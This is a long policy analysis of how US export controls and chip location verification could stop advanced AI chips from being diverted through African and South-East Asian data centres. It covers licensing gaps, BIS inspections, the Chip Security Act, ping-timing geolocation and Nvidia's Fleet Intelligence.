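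| Host country | Position in US rules | Does a local buyer need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, Indonesia | Named in the November 2026 rule | Yes |
| Egypt | Group D:4 | Yes |
| Morocco, South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria | In none of the three groups | No |

Egypt is on the missile list, along with much of the Middle East, so the AI data centre that Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy plan there, with power for about 8,000 chips, will need a licence for its hardware. BIS could attach conditions, such as regular inventories or access for inspectors. Morocco is not on the list, so the operators of the far larger site near Casablanca could install its 200,000 chips without applying to BIS. If licensing were designed around diversion risk, the Casablanca site would get the closest scrutiny.

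Other African countries in D:5 include Libya, Sudan, Somalia, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Zimbabwe. Companies based there count towards the 12 million TPP just as Chinese ones do. A Zimbabwean bank that uses Cassava's chips in Cape Town is very unlikely to need 760 of them, but Cassava would have to know who owns the bank.

Sales to South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria or Morocco that need no licence are still subject to rules. A Johannesburg subsidiary of a Chinese company would need a licence for any advanced AI chip, as would a seller who knew that the goods were going on to Shenzhen. When no one applies for a licence, officials do not vet the buyer in advance, and an inspector has no licence conditions to check later. The servers for Centurion come from a Taiwanese manufacturer. If they travel directly from Taiwan, the seller need not file an American export declaration either, so BIS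 might not know that they had arrived.

The US government can tighten these rules by quickly adding a country to the licence list. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a worse place in the export-control system. That threat would worry Morocco's government, which wants the investment. But any penalty would come after the fact, because officials would first need evidence of diversion, which is harder to collect without licences.

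### Who goes to look?

BIS is small for an agency with a worldwide task. It had a budget of $191 million in 2024 and fewer than 600 staff, who also handle machine tools, aircraft parts, chemicals and everything else on the US control lists. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026, which is less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro indictment.

About a dozen export control officers work abroad, attached to American embassies and consulates in cities such as Beijing, Dubai, New Delhi, Istanbul and Singapore. None was based in Africa as of 2024. The Center for a New American Security pointed out in 2025 that a single officer covered South-East Asia and Australasia, which include four of the five countries with new licence requirements. BIS also sends agents from the United States on inspection trips of a week or two, which it calls Sentinel visits, and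 embassy staff can do the inspections instead.

Together these officials carried out more than 1,500 end-use checks in 2023, a record at the time, covering every kind of controlled product. In a pre-licence check, an official visits the proposed buyer to see whether the company exists and plausibly needs the goods. After shipment, officials check on the goods. The result is "favourable" if everything matches the paperwork, so it can be wrong if someone has prepared the site.

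Because these visits need the host government's consent, BIS adopted a policy in October 2022 for governments that stall. If BIS asks for a check and the host government prevents it for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes exports to it slower and more difficult. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List, which cuts it off from most American technology. This is unfair to an honest company, but gives it a strong reason to lobby its government to allow the visit. The policy worked in China, where BIS had struggled for years to arrange checks. Within a few months the Chinese authorities let many of them go ahead, and BIS took about two dozen companies off the Unverified List.

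The policy should work at least as well against a company like Cassava, whose expansion depends on Nvidia's chips. It might fail if a government's relations with Washington are so bad that it would rather have a dispute than cooperate. South Africa has been in open dispute with the Trump administration since early 2025, over land reform among other things, and China is its largest trading partner. Still, one export control officer in Johannesburg could visit every known AI site in sub-Saharan Africa several times a year, and would cost BIS less than a few servers.

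### What host-country law adds

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, obliges every country to control exports that could help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but no treaty requires similar controls on AI chips. The US limits on these chips are national policy, so sending a server from Nairobi to Shenzhen may break US law without breaking any export-control law in Kenya.

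Malaysia is the best equipped of the host countries to enforce export rules. Its Strategic Trade Act 2010 covers exports, goods in transit and brokering, with penalties that include prison and fines of millions of ringgit. In July 2025 the trade ministry extended the Act to AI chips. Anyone who exports or tranships high-performance chips of American origin now needs a Malaysian permit and must notify the ministry 30 days ahead. The ministry can therefore refuse shipments that a customs officer would have considered legal a year earlier. This was a big change, since Malaysia's home minister had told visiting US Treasury officials in May 2024 that the country recognised only UN sanctions.

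Malaysia's permit covers only chips that leave the country. It does not apply to a Chinese company that rents them in Johor, and it does little to stop an exporter who declares servers as something else. The known prosecutions over chips that passed through Malaysia have been brought in the United States and Singapore. Malaysia earns a great deal from its data centres, and China is its largest trading partner, so Malaysian officials have reasons to satisfy the US government without investigating too closely.

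South Africa has had a law on weapons-related goods since 1993. It is the only African member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The Wassenaar list includes high-performance computers but has no equivalent of the US limits on AI chips. South African courts have convicted people for trade in weapons-related goods. In 2007 Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer living in South Africa, pleaded guilty over his part in building equipment near Johannesburg for Libya's secret uranium-enrichment programme and received a suspended sentence.

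An earlier case resembles chip diversion more closely. In 2003 Asher Karni, a businessman in Cape Town, ordered 200 triggered spark gaps from an American manufacturer. Hospitals use these fast electrical switches to break up kidney stones, but they can also detonate a nuclear weapon. The papers named a hospital in Soweto as the end user, which was plausible except for the quantity. An anonymous informant in South Africa tipped off the Americans, who had the first 66 devices disabled before shipment and followed them through Cape Town to Pakistan. Agents arrested Karni when he flew to Colorado on holiday, and an American court sentenced him to three years in prison. They caught him because an insider talked and because he travelled to the United States. South African customs let the goods in and out on false papers, and has since done the same with a lot of stolen copper.

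Kenya has no general law on strategic trade, although officials have worked for years on a bill, so prosecutors would have to rely on ordinary customs offences. Under the East African Community's customs law, which Kenya shares with its neighbours, a false declaration carries up to three years in prison or a fine of up to $10,000. The maximum fine is about 2% of the price of one new AI server, based on Cassava's planned spending, though customs could also seize the goods.

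Nigeria also lacks a general strategic-trade law, but it does control some imports. Companies need an end-user certificate from the office of the National Security Adviser to bring in certain sensitive goods, such as drones and explosives. Adding AI servers to that list would be a simple way to record every machine that arrives legally. The certificate would be of little use if companies could get it through bribery, a serious concern given Nigeria's corruption score. Even so, it would name a buyer and an address that an American inspector could use.

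Morocco may receive far more chips than the other African countries. In the early 2020s it adopted a law on trade in goods with both civilian and military uses, but its customs service has had few occasions to apply the law to computers.

Customs officers everywhere focus mostly on imports, which bring in duty, so they give less attention to exports such as diverted servers. The World Bank's 2023 Logistics Performance Index uses a survey of freight companies to rate the efficiency of customs clearance from 1 to 5. It gives Malaysia and South Africa 3.3 and Nigeria 2.4. These scores mostly reflect how fast and predictable clearance is, and fast, predictable clearance also helps smugglers.

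If local law does not help, American prosecutors can ask for extradition, but treaties usually require the conduct to be a serious crime in both countries. A lawyer for a Nairobi reseller could argue that sending a computer to China is legal in Kenya. Prosecutors would do better to base charges on the lies that diversion nearly always involves, as Singapore did when it charged three men with fraud instead of an export offence. Every host country has laws against fraud and false papers that it can enforce without endorsing American policy on China.

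### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is a bill in the US Congress that would make exporters fit AI chips with a way to detect diversion. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced it in May 2025 with a six-month deadline. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version with a longer deadline in March 2026 (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). That version gives the commerce secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that goes to a foreign country or changes hands inside one.

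Because of the word "every", the requirement would apply to the chip whether or not its destination needs a licence. It would therefore cover future shipments to South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Morocco, filling much of the gap that the country groups leave.

The mechanism can be outside the chip. The committee's definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and the listed options include "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination and timing signals between the chip and a trusted server. The Commerce Department would choose, and one method would be enough. The bill also requires only what is practicable, using techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law. A cautious department could meet the requirement with a yearly on-site audit.

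Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. The alleged sticker-swapping in the Supermicro case is an example of such preparation. Auditors would also have to travel to places where even local inspectors are scarce. For a host country with weak enforcement, the choice of mechanism matters more than whether the bill passes.

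### The dispute over tracking

Supporters of the bill point first to BIS's staff shortage. If chips could report their approximate location, a handful of officials could monitor hundreds of thousands of them and visit only those that stopped reporting or turned up in the wrong country. Sellers would also learn of diversion while the police could still trace the chips. Cotton and his allies add that if the government were confident about where chips are, it could approve sales to more countries faster. That would appeal to Malaysian companies, which must now apply for licences while their American rivals do not.

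The chip industry, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, its main American lobby group, opposes the mandate because nobody has tested location tracking on this scale and it may prove infeasible. But Nvidia seems to have been less pessimistic in private. According to an MIT Technology Review report that Newsroom America summarised in November 2026, Nvidia told Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who supports the bill, that the tracking requirements were technically doable. Foster has an interest in presenting his own bill as workable, and the public has only his side of the conversation. However, he is a physicist who used to design chips, so he is unlikely to have misunderstood the answer. Nvidia has since offered customers optional software, Fleet Intelligence, that can report where their GPUs are.

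Both sides could be partly right, because a feature that works for a willing customer may fail against an owner who wants to hide his chips. The objection is also weaker against a bill that accepts on-site audits, since accountants have carried these out for centuries.

The industry's other technical worry is security. Attackers can probe any code that responds to outside requests, and a flaw in it could expose every chip of that model at once. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips should have no "backdoors" or "kill switches", meaning secret ways in or ways to turn them off remotely. This argument is persuasive about kill switches but applies much less to a signed reply that reveals only a chip's identity and how long its message took. The committee's text, as Rehman quotes it, calls for verifying location and does not mention disabling chips. Buyers would have to trust that a later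 law would not require more than that.

Distrust of tracking could also hurt chip sales. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, citing American proposals for tracking, and Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. Other governments could similarly come to distrust hardware that reports to a server under American influence, especially if they are paying for "sovereign" AI. Huawei, the Chinese company that already supplies much of Africa's telecoms equipment, would be glad to offer an alternative, but for now it makes too few AI chips to meet demand in China. An African buyer who rejects Nvidia over tracking would therefore have few alternatives, though that could change while the law is in force.

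### Where the bill stands

In July 2026 members of Congress moved to attach three export-control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. These are the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act, which would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. China protested at the plan (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

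Events at Nvidia then helped the bill's supporters. Huang resigned in November after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, and Nvidia soon reinstated him. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) links the episode to the new interest in legislation. On 30 November, the day before House committees interviewed Huang, the company announced wider compliance programmes (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

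Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described him as the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed and said the final text was due within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act is likely to become law, but last-minute bargaining with the White House could still change it or remove it from the bill.

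If the president signs the March wording in December 2026, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement. It will apply to chips that sellers export or transfer after that, so it would not cover the 2,000 GPUs already in Cape Town until someone moved or sold them.

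## How does chip location verification work?

*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report by CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares seven ways of checking where a chip is. Only two met the report's standard: inspector visits and ping-based location verification, which times the chip's replies to a trusted server.

### The methods CSET compared

Feldgoise told Tavenner that an effective method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, this means that someone other than the owner can confirm the result, the result is precise enough to show whether the chip is where it should be, cheating is hard for the owner, and the check is practical to repeat for as long as the chip is in use.

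| Method | How it works | Main weakness | Met all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site and checks the chips | Takes a lot of staff time and travel | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner posts selected chips to an inspector | Shows that the owner can get hold of the chips, not where they normally run | No |
| Video inspection | An inspector directs a video tour from a distance | The owner controls the camera and the scene | No |
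| Inventory software | A program on each server lists the chips inside | Runs on machines that the owner controls | No |
| Satellite positioning | A receiver works out its position from GPS or similar signals | Easy to fake, with poor reception indoors | No |
| Network topology | Software infers the location from nearby networks or an internet address | Relies on systems that are easy to mislead | No |
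| Ping-based verification | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | Gives only a rough location | Yes |

According to Feldgoise, all five rejected methods fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. Security is hard to achieve because the person holding the chip may be the smuggler. For example, a video tour costs much less than a visit, but Avellar (2026) warns in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that an owner could stage the tour or use AI to fake the feed.

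Ping-based verification passed even though it is by far the least precise of the electronic methods. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives typical errors for each. GPS is usually accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, methods based on nearby networks to between 50 and 500 metres in most cities, and ping timing to between 10 and 1,000 kilometres. But equipment costing about $200 can fake a GPS signal, whereas a chip's owner can't easily falsify ping timing. That matters more to export officials than precision, because they mostly need to know which country a chip is in.

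The pass mark for physical inspection applies only if the inspector checks the chips' electronic identities, because the alleged dummy servers in the Supermicro case suggest that a visit alone isn't secure. Those identities depend on the same secret keys as ping-based verification.

### From the factory to the landmark server

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a later technical outline with the same title as the IAPS study, draws on interviews with seven academics to explain how ping-based verification could work in practice. For example, a cloud company in Johor might have just bought a server with eight GPUs.

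The manufacturer first puts a secret key in each chip at the factory and issues a certificate for it. The chip can use the key to sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. When the chip is sold, a registry records its identifier, its buyer and the location where the buyer has said it will run. The outline treats a registry as valuable but optional. Without one, however, a landmark server could show roughly where a chip is but not whether it belongs there.

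The company in Johor then has to open its firewall, which normally blocks unexpected messages from outside. The server makes an encrypted connection to a landmark, which is a trusted machine at a known place, and the landmark passes the server's network address to other landmarks in the region. The system's operator can rent landmarks from cloud providers instead of building them.

Each landmark sends an unpredictable random number, called a challenge, and starts a timer. Most GPUs can't communicate over the internet directly, so the server's CPU receives the number and passes it to the GPU. The GPU signs it with a secret key, and the CPU sends the signed reply back. The CPU must not have access to this key, or it could answer without the GPU. Some newer products put the CPU and GPU in one package, which makes them harder to separate.

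When the reply arrives, the landmark stops its clock and checks the signature. The clock must be in the landmark because the owner could alter one in Johor. The chip also needs proof that it is communicating with a real landmark. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus explains that an owner could impersonate outside servers within a private data centre, and a chip that measured its own distance from them would get the wrong answer.

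The landmark typically repeats the test about 20 times and keeps the fastest result. Congestion can only slow a message down, so the shortest time best reflects the length of the route. If 19 replies take between 5 and 9 milliseconds and one takes 4, the landmark uses the 4-millisecond result.

### What a four-millisecond reply proves

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. A message to the chip and back has to cover the distance twice, which gives the formula:

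distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × 200,000 km/s

For the chip in Johor, which answers a landmark in Singapore in 4 milliseconds, or 0.004 seconds:

½ × 0.004 s × 200,000 km/s = 400 km

The chip is therefore no more than 400 kilometres from the landmark. Each additional millisecond of round-trip time raises this limit by 100 kilometres. The limit holds even if one direction takes longer than the other, because it depends only on the total time, and the message must cover at least the straight-line distance each way.

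Johor Bahru, the state capital, is in fact only about 25 kilometres from central Singapore. The signal needs a quarter of a millisecond for the round trip, and the rest of the time goes on indirect cable routes, network switches and the chip's own work in signing the reply. The same sum gives the fastest possible reply from other cities:

| Chip's location | Distance from Singapore | Fastest possible reply over fibre |
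|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru | 25 km | 0.25 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 3 ms |
| Jakarta | 890 km | 9 ms |
| Bangkok | 1,430 km | 14 ms |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms |
| Shanghai | 3,800 km | 38 ms |

A 4-millisecond reply rules out Shenzhen by a wide margin, but it doesn't prove that the chip is in Malaysia, because the 400-kilometre circle also contains Singapore and the Indonesian island of Batam. Since November, moving a Malaysian company's chips from Johor to Batam has generally required an American licence, but chips moved without one could still reply in 4 milliseconds.

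More landmarks narrow the possible area, because the chip has to lie inside every circle. Adding servers in Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta would shrink it considerably, but it would still be hard to tell Johor Bahru from Singapore, which are joined by a causeway about a kilometre long. CSET puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles, or 32 kilometres, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A timing error of a third of a millisecond would produce an error that large.

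The technical outline recommends a tighter distance limit than the physical one. Internet traffic rarely follows a straight line at full speed, so a delay of 4 milliseconds usually means a distance well under 400 kilometres. To find out how far under, the landmarks ping one another over known distances. The results give a curve of the greatest distance normally seen at each delay, set so that about 95% of the measurements fall below it.

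This produces a smaller circle, but it is a statistical estimate. About one in twenty of the measurements used to draw the curve lay outside it. An investigator could reasonably use the smaller circle to decide which sites to look at first, but should rely on the physical limit when telling a court that a chip can't have been somewhere.

### Why delay can only make a chip look farther away

If the owner secretly moves the server to Shenzhen, the message has to travel 2,600 kilometres each way, so the reply takes at least 26 milliseconds and the landmark can no longer place the chip within 400 kilometres. Sending the traffic through a relay in Singapore doesn't help, because the challenge still has to reach the chip and return. The chip can't prepare its answer early either, because it has to sign a random number it hasn't yet received. The owner can add delay, but that only enlarges the circle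 in which the chip could be.

A slow connection can therefore make an honest owner look suspicious, but a dishonest owner can't make a distant chip look close. If the chip in Johor took 40 milliseconds to reply, it could be anywhere within 4,000 kilometres, including Johor, Shenzhen and Shanghai, so the result would not be evidence of smuggling. Under the outline, officials would act only on a pattern that lasts for hours or days, which matters most where networks are poor.

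Signals travel through ordinary glass fibre at 200,000 kilometres a second, but radio signals travel 50% faster. An official who wanted a limit that no technology could beat would use the full speed of light, which raises the distance from 400 kilometres to 600. That is still more than 1,000 kilometres short of mainland China.

The other condition is that the chip's key stays secret. The landmark measures the distance to whatever machine produces the signature, even if that machine isn't the chip. If somebody copied the key to a computer in Singapore, that computer could answer in 4 milliseconds while the chip ran in Shenzhen.

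Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, take this danger seriously because an owner has all the time and physical access needed to attack a chip. They propose identifying each GPU by small differences in how the hardware behaves, which are harder to copy than a number. Their prototype recognised GPUs it had measured before with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. A working system would have to recognise hundreds of thousands of chips as they age and run at different temperatures. With 100,000 chips, an error rate of 0.1% would produce 100 mistakes in each round of checks.

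For now, each chip has its own key, which limits the damage from a stolen key. Someone who extracted one key could impersonate only that chip, and would have to repeat the work 2,000 times to hide a cluster the size of Cape Town's. A flaw that exposed the keys of a whole product line would be much worse.

### Other weak points

An adversary might attack parts of the system other than the keys. Software on the server could have flaws. An unusually fast private line could make the calibrated estimate too small, though it would not break the physical limit. Maarten Bron of the test-equipment maker Keysight told Semiconductor Engineering that someone could in theory use identities recovered from retired chips to disguise other chips.

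Insiders could also tamper with a landmark, and evidence from South African depots suggests that some would do it for little money. The outline addresses this by placing many landmarks in different companies' buildings and combining their results, so that a few false ones don't change the answer. The people who run the registry could do more harm, because changing a chip's approved address would make an unauthorised move look legitimate.

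IAPS judges that moderately or highly capable adversaries can manipulate timing checks, but that the checks would probably deter most others from trying. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* similarly presents them as an early warning that is useful but not completely secure. That seems a fair standard, since most places currently have no check at all after delivery. But a Chinese defence laboratory that needs only a few dozen chips may be willing to spend a great deal on each one.

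Even without hacking, the system can't locate a chip in a crate, because the chip has no power or network connection and can't reply. Avellar notes that timing offers little visibility during shipping and storage, which is when thieves in the United States have stolen most of the hardware in known cases. If six pallets of servers disappear on the road from California to Texas, the landmarks can't help locate them until somebody plugs them in and connects them to the internet, which the buyer may never do. The useful sign of theft would be that the chips hadn't started replying by the date they should have.

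Local theft is also hard to detect by distance. A GPU stolen from the Samrand campus and sold to a small firm in neighbouring Midrand would still be within CSET's 32 kilometres. Checking the GPU's identity would reveal more than checking its location. IAPS compares the idea to mobile-phone registers, which list the unique number of every phone reported stolen so that networks can refuse to connect it. A chip registry could mark stolen GPUs in the same way, and a landmark would recognise a stolen GPU's signature as soon as it came online.

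Machines can also check on one another. Mark Tehranipoor, of the University of Florida and Caspia Technologies, described to Semiconductor Engineering a technique in which neighbouring systems exchange pings. If someone removes one system, the others detect its absence, although none of them can establish where in the world it is. The technique is better suited to detecting the theft of a few servers from a rack than the diversion of a whole consignment, because a smuggler who moves all the machines together keeps the group intact.

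No location check can detect remote access to a chip, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out. The article's argument that tracking isn't feasible on a large scale is less convincing, because it assumes that officials need to know what every chip is doing. Proof that a chip is not in China is useful by itself.

### From the 2024 proposal to field tests

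Much of this design comes from the 2024 IAPS study by Brass and Aarne. Locating a chip without knowing where to look is difficult and requires a dense network of landmarks, but showing that it is not in a forbidden country is much easier. They thought this second check was worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

One example uses Japan and China, with real measurements of internet delays. This pair is relatively easy to tell apart because, by the formula, a chip that answers a landmark in Tokyo within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, and no part of mainland China is that close. Officials could rule out mainland China without knowing whether the chip was in Tokyo, Osaka or Sendai.

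The study also suggested watching for changes in response time. If a chip has replied in 4 milliseconds for months and suddenly takes 45, someone may have moved it. A damaged cable or a new internet provider could also cause the delay, so the change would only be a reason to investigate.

Its main finding was that chip designers could add such a system through software alone, for less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. AI Frontiers also reports that it would only take an update to the chip's firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. That is about what two eight-GPU servers would cost at the rate Cassava plans to spend. The figure is a 2024 estimate rather than the measured cost of a working system, and governments could easily exceed it once they hired people to investigate alarms.

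Researchers had already tested the underlying technique on other internet machines. The technical outline cites two measurements:

| Study | Region | Landmarks | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohls and Diaz, 2022 | Europe | 80, drawn from a network of 3,500 machines | Median error under 100 km |
| Sheng and colleagues, 2024 | United States | 450 | Similar |

A median error under 100 kilometres means that half of the estimates were off by less than that, but some of the rest may have been off by much more. Both regions also have unusually dense and fast networks. The results support the claim that timing can generally distinguish one large country from another in well-connected places. They provide less evidence about Kenya or Nigeria, and none about how well a GPU protects its key.

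Since then, developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The H100 is important because it is already in use in very large numbers and turns up repeatedly in smuggling cases. A demonstration with cooperative owners doesn't test the hardest case, which is an owner trying to defeat the system. No published field test has covered a large fleet of AI chips held by people with a reason to cheat.

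### Is timing cheaper than visiting?

CSET compared the cost of its two approved methods, ping-based verification and physical inspection, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. For each scenario, it modelled what both methods would cost and how many diverted chips each could be expected to detect. Inspection did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pinging in any scenario. In its summary of the study, CSET recommends a ping-based system supplemented by a small number of physical inspections.

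A simplified example, with figures chosen only for illustration, shows why timing has such an advantage. Suppose 100,000 chips are spread over 200 sites, and a visit costs $5,000 including travel:

- One visit to each site: 200 × $5,000 = $1 million a year
- Landmarks, if IAPS's $1 million lasts four years: $250,000 a year

The landmarks would cost a quarter as much as inspections and could check every chip every day, whereas inspectors would visit each site once a year. Adding another 100,000 chips would hardly raise the cost of the landmarks but could double the number of visits. On these figures, visits would be cheaper only if there were fewer than 50 sites. Africa has far fewer known AI sites than that, but they wouldn't need their own system if one already existed for the rest of the world.

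Running a model millions of times shows whether its result holds under different assumptions about costs and smuggling, but it can't replace a trial with real chips. Feldgoise himself says that ping-based verification has serious limitations. He expects it to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling it would deter.

A few inspections can add a lot if the inspector chooses the machines at random. Suppose the planned site near Casablanca had reached its full size, with 25,000 eight-GPU servers on its books, and that 3% of them were missing. The chance that a random check of 100 servers would find at least one missing is:

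1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The result would be worthless if the owner chose the 100 servers or had time to borrow replacements. Avellar sensibly suggests using timing first to detect anomalies, then following them up with a video check or a visit.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already provides some location verification. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional monitoring tool to help data-centre operators keep their GPUs running, and released the finished service in May 2026. Nvidia said little about smuggling at first. When Reuters asked, the company confirmed that the tool could indicate which country chips were in but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

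The customer installs a small program, or agent, on each server. It continuously sends Nvidia's cloud service data on power use, temperature, workload, memory, network connections and errors. Operators can see on one screen that a GPU in Johor is overheating or that a rack in Cape Town is idle. The agent can read this information but cannot change how the server works, and Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check this.

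Fleet Intelligence also uses attestation, in which a chip produces a cryptographically signed statement about its identity and software. The agent requests measurements of the GPU's current state, which the GPU signs with a certificate stored on the device. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with the values expected for genuine, unaltered firmware and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia said when it released the service that these checks run daily or whenever the customer requests them.

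Attestation would be a strong defence against the trick alleged in the Supermicro case, because a dummy server with a real server's serial-number sticker has no GPU key to sign with. But Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell chips, which include the 400 or so B300s planned for Centurion, and on the newer Vera Rubin generation. It can monitor the older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, but not attest them. Developers have demonstrated timing on H100s, so older chips could perhaps take part in some form of location check, though with weaker assurance.

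How the service establishes location is less clear. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes "compute zones", which are groups of machines in the same data centre, state or country. New machines appear as "Unassigned" until the customer chooses a zone for them, so a dishonest customer could choose the wrong one. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Nvidia also uses communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, but the guide doesn't describe this check.

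The difference matters because CSET put inventory software among the methods that are not secure enough. If Fleet Intelligence combines attestation with timing by trusted landmarks, it could come close to the ping-based system that CSET recommends. If the location is mainly a label chosen by the customer, Fleet Intelligence is a very good inventory with unreliable locations. Nvidia could settle the question by publishing the timing method and letting outsiders test it.

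On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers". A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out GPUs. Nvidia now described the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time. Nvidia said it would also continue to check chips at customers' sites after delivery.

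That is a small share of the chips in use, and less than a quarter of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers took to China in 2024 and 2025. More importantly, until then customers had installed the software voluntarily, which a smuggler would be unlikely to do. Making it compulsory for some buyers is therefore a bigger change than adding another 100,000 chips whose owners volunteer.

Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia's announcement did not give a starting date, list the chips covered or explain what would happen to a company that refused. Nvidia also did not say whether BIS would receive the data outside an audit. Record-keeping may be another problem, because the service keeps data for 365 days by default and lets customers change the period, while US export rules generally require companies to keep their records for five years.

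Nvidia has few ways to enforce the requirement on chips it has already delivered. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, the software has no kill switch, so the company could not turn off GPUs it found in China, although it could probably use the data to work out how they got there. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favours location checks, shares Nvidia's worry about the security of remote shutdown, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Nvidia's practical sanction is to refuse further sales, repairs and support, which would hurt a growing cloud company far more than a smuggler who has finished buying.

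Honest companies may accept Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software if it helps them get chips. International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server supplier with a regional hub in Malaysia, now faces extra checks on customers there who had already passed its screening. Its sales chief, Richard Rudometkin, said the company would gladly promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that led to approvals (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool is free, so the main burdens are running it and sharing operating data with Nvidia.

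Cassava and Stratos Lab both rent out GPUs in South Africa, so they would probably count as neoclouds. Megaspeed probably would have too, if the rule had existed when it was buying. The shell companies in the Houston and Tampa cases did not present themselves as cloud providers, and the requirement as announced would not have applied to them.

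## Does location verification still work with poor networks, power cuts and no one to follow up?

Ping-based verification can work well in Africa if there is a landmark server nearby. Working out why a server has stopped replying is harder, and getting someone to go and check is harder still. A hypothetical site in Cape Town the size of Cassava's would have 2,000 chips in 250 servers, and each server would be expected to reply to a landmark once a day.

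### What a slow reply proves

Internet providers can pass traffic to one another directly at an internet exchange, a building where they connect their networks. If two Cape Town providers have no such connection, a message between them may travel through Europe. London is about 14,500 kilometres away by undersea cable, so the trip there and back takes around 145 milliseconds before any delay at the switches. If the landmark's challenge goes through London and the reply comes straight back, the total could easily be 170 milliseconds:

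½ × 0.170 s × 200,000 km/s = 17,000 km

A circle of that size around Cape Town contains all of China and Russia. It leaves out Hawaii, the Aleutian Islands and much of the North Pacific. The seller would learn almost nothing about where the chip is, even though the chip and the landmark were in the same city.

A landmark in London would be no better, even with faster cables. London is roughly 9,600 kilometres from both Cape Town and Shenzhen, so a perfect reply from Cape Town could equally have come from Shenzhen.

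A well-connected landmark in Cape Town might get its reply in 2 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 200 kilometres. But the seller can show that the chip is not in China with much less precision than that. The limits below come from the distance between each landmark and the nearest part of China, which for the African cities is the remote western border:

| Landmark | Nearest part of China | A faster reply than this rules China out |
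|---|---|---|
| Singapore (for Johor) | 2,000 km | 20 ms |
| Cairo | 4,000 km | 40 ms |
| Nairobi | 5,700 km | 57 ms |
| Casablanca | 7,000 km | 70 ms |
| Lagos | 7,800 km | 78 ms |
| Cape Town | 9,700 km | 97 ms |

Johor has good networks but the least room for delay, while Cape Town has the most room. A landmark in Johannesburg would be close enough for Cape Town, because a reply over that distance usually takes about 20 milliseconds. These limits are meant only to rule out China. A chip that replies to a Cape Town landmark in 90 milliseconds could still be in Dubai or Tehran.

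### How often African traffic takes the long way round

Most studies of African internet routes are old, and they found many detours. Josiah Chavula and colleagues reported in 2014 that more than three-quarters of the traffic between African universities left the continent, and that it took over twice as long as traffic that stayed. Research cited in *Where is My Next Hop?* (2017), a study of Indian Ocean islands, found that some African commercial providers also connected to one another in Europe or Asia, even though South Africa and West Africa had numerous internet exchanges. Agreements between providers were the main cause, so another undersea cable would not shorten the delays.

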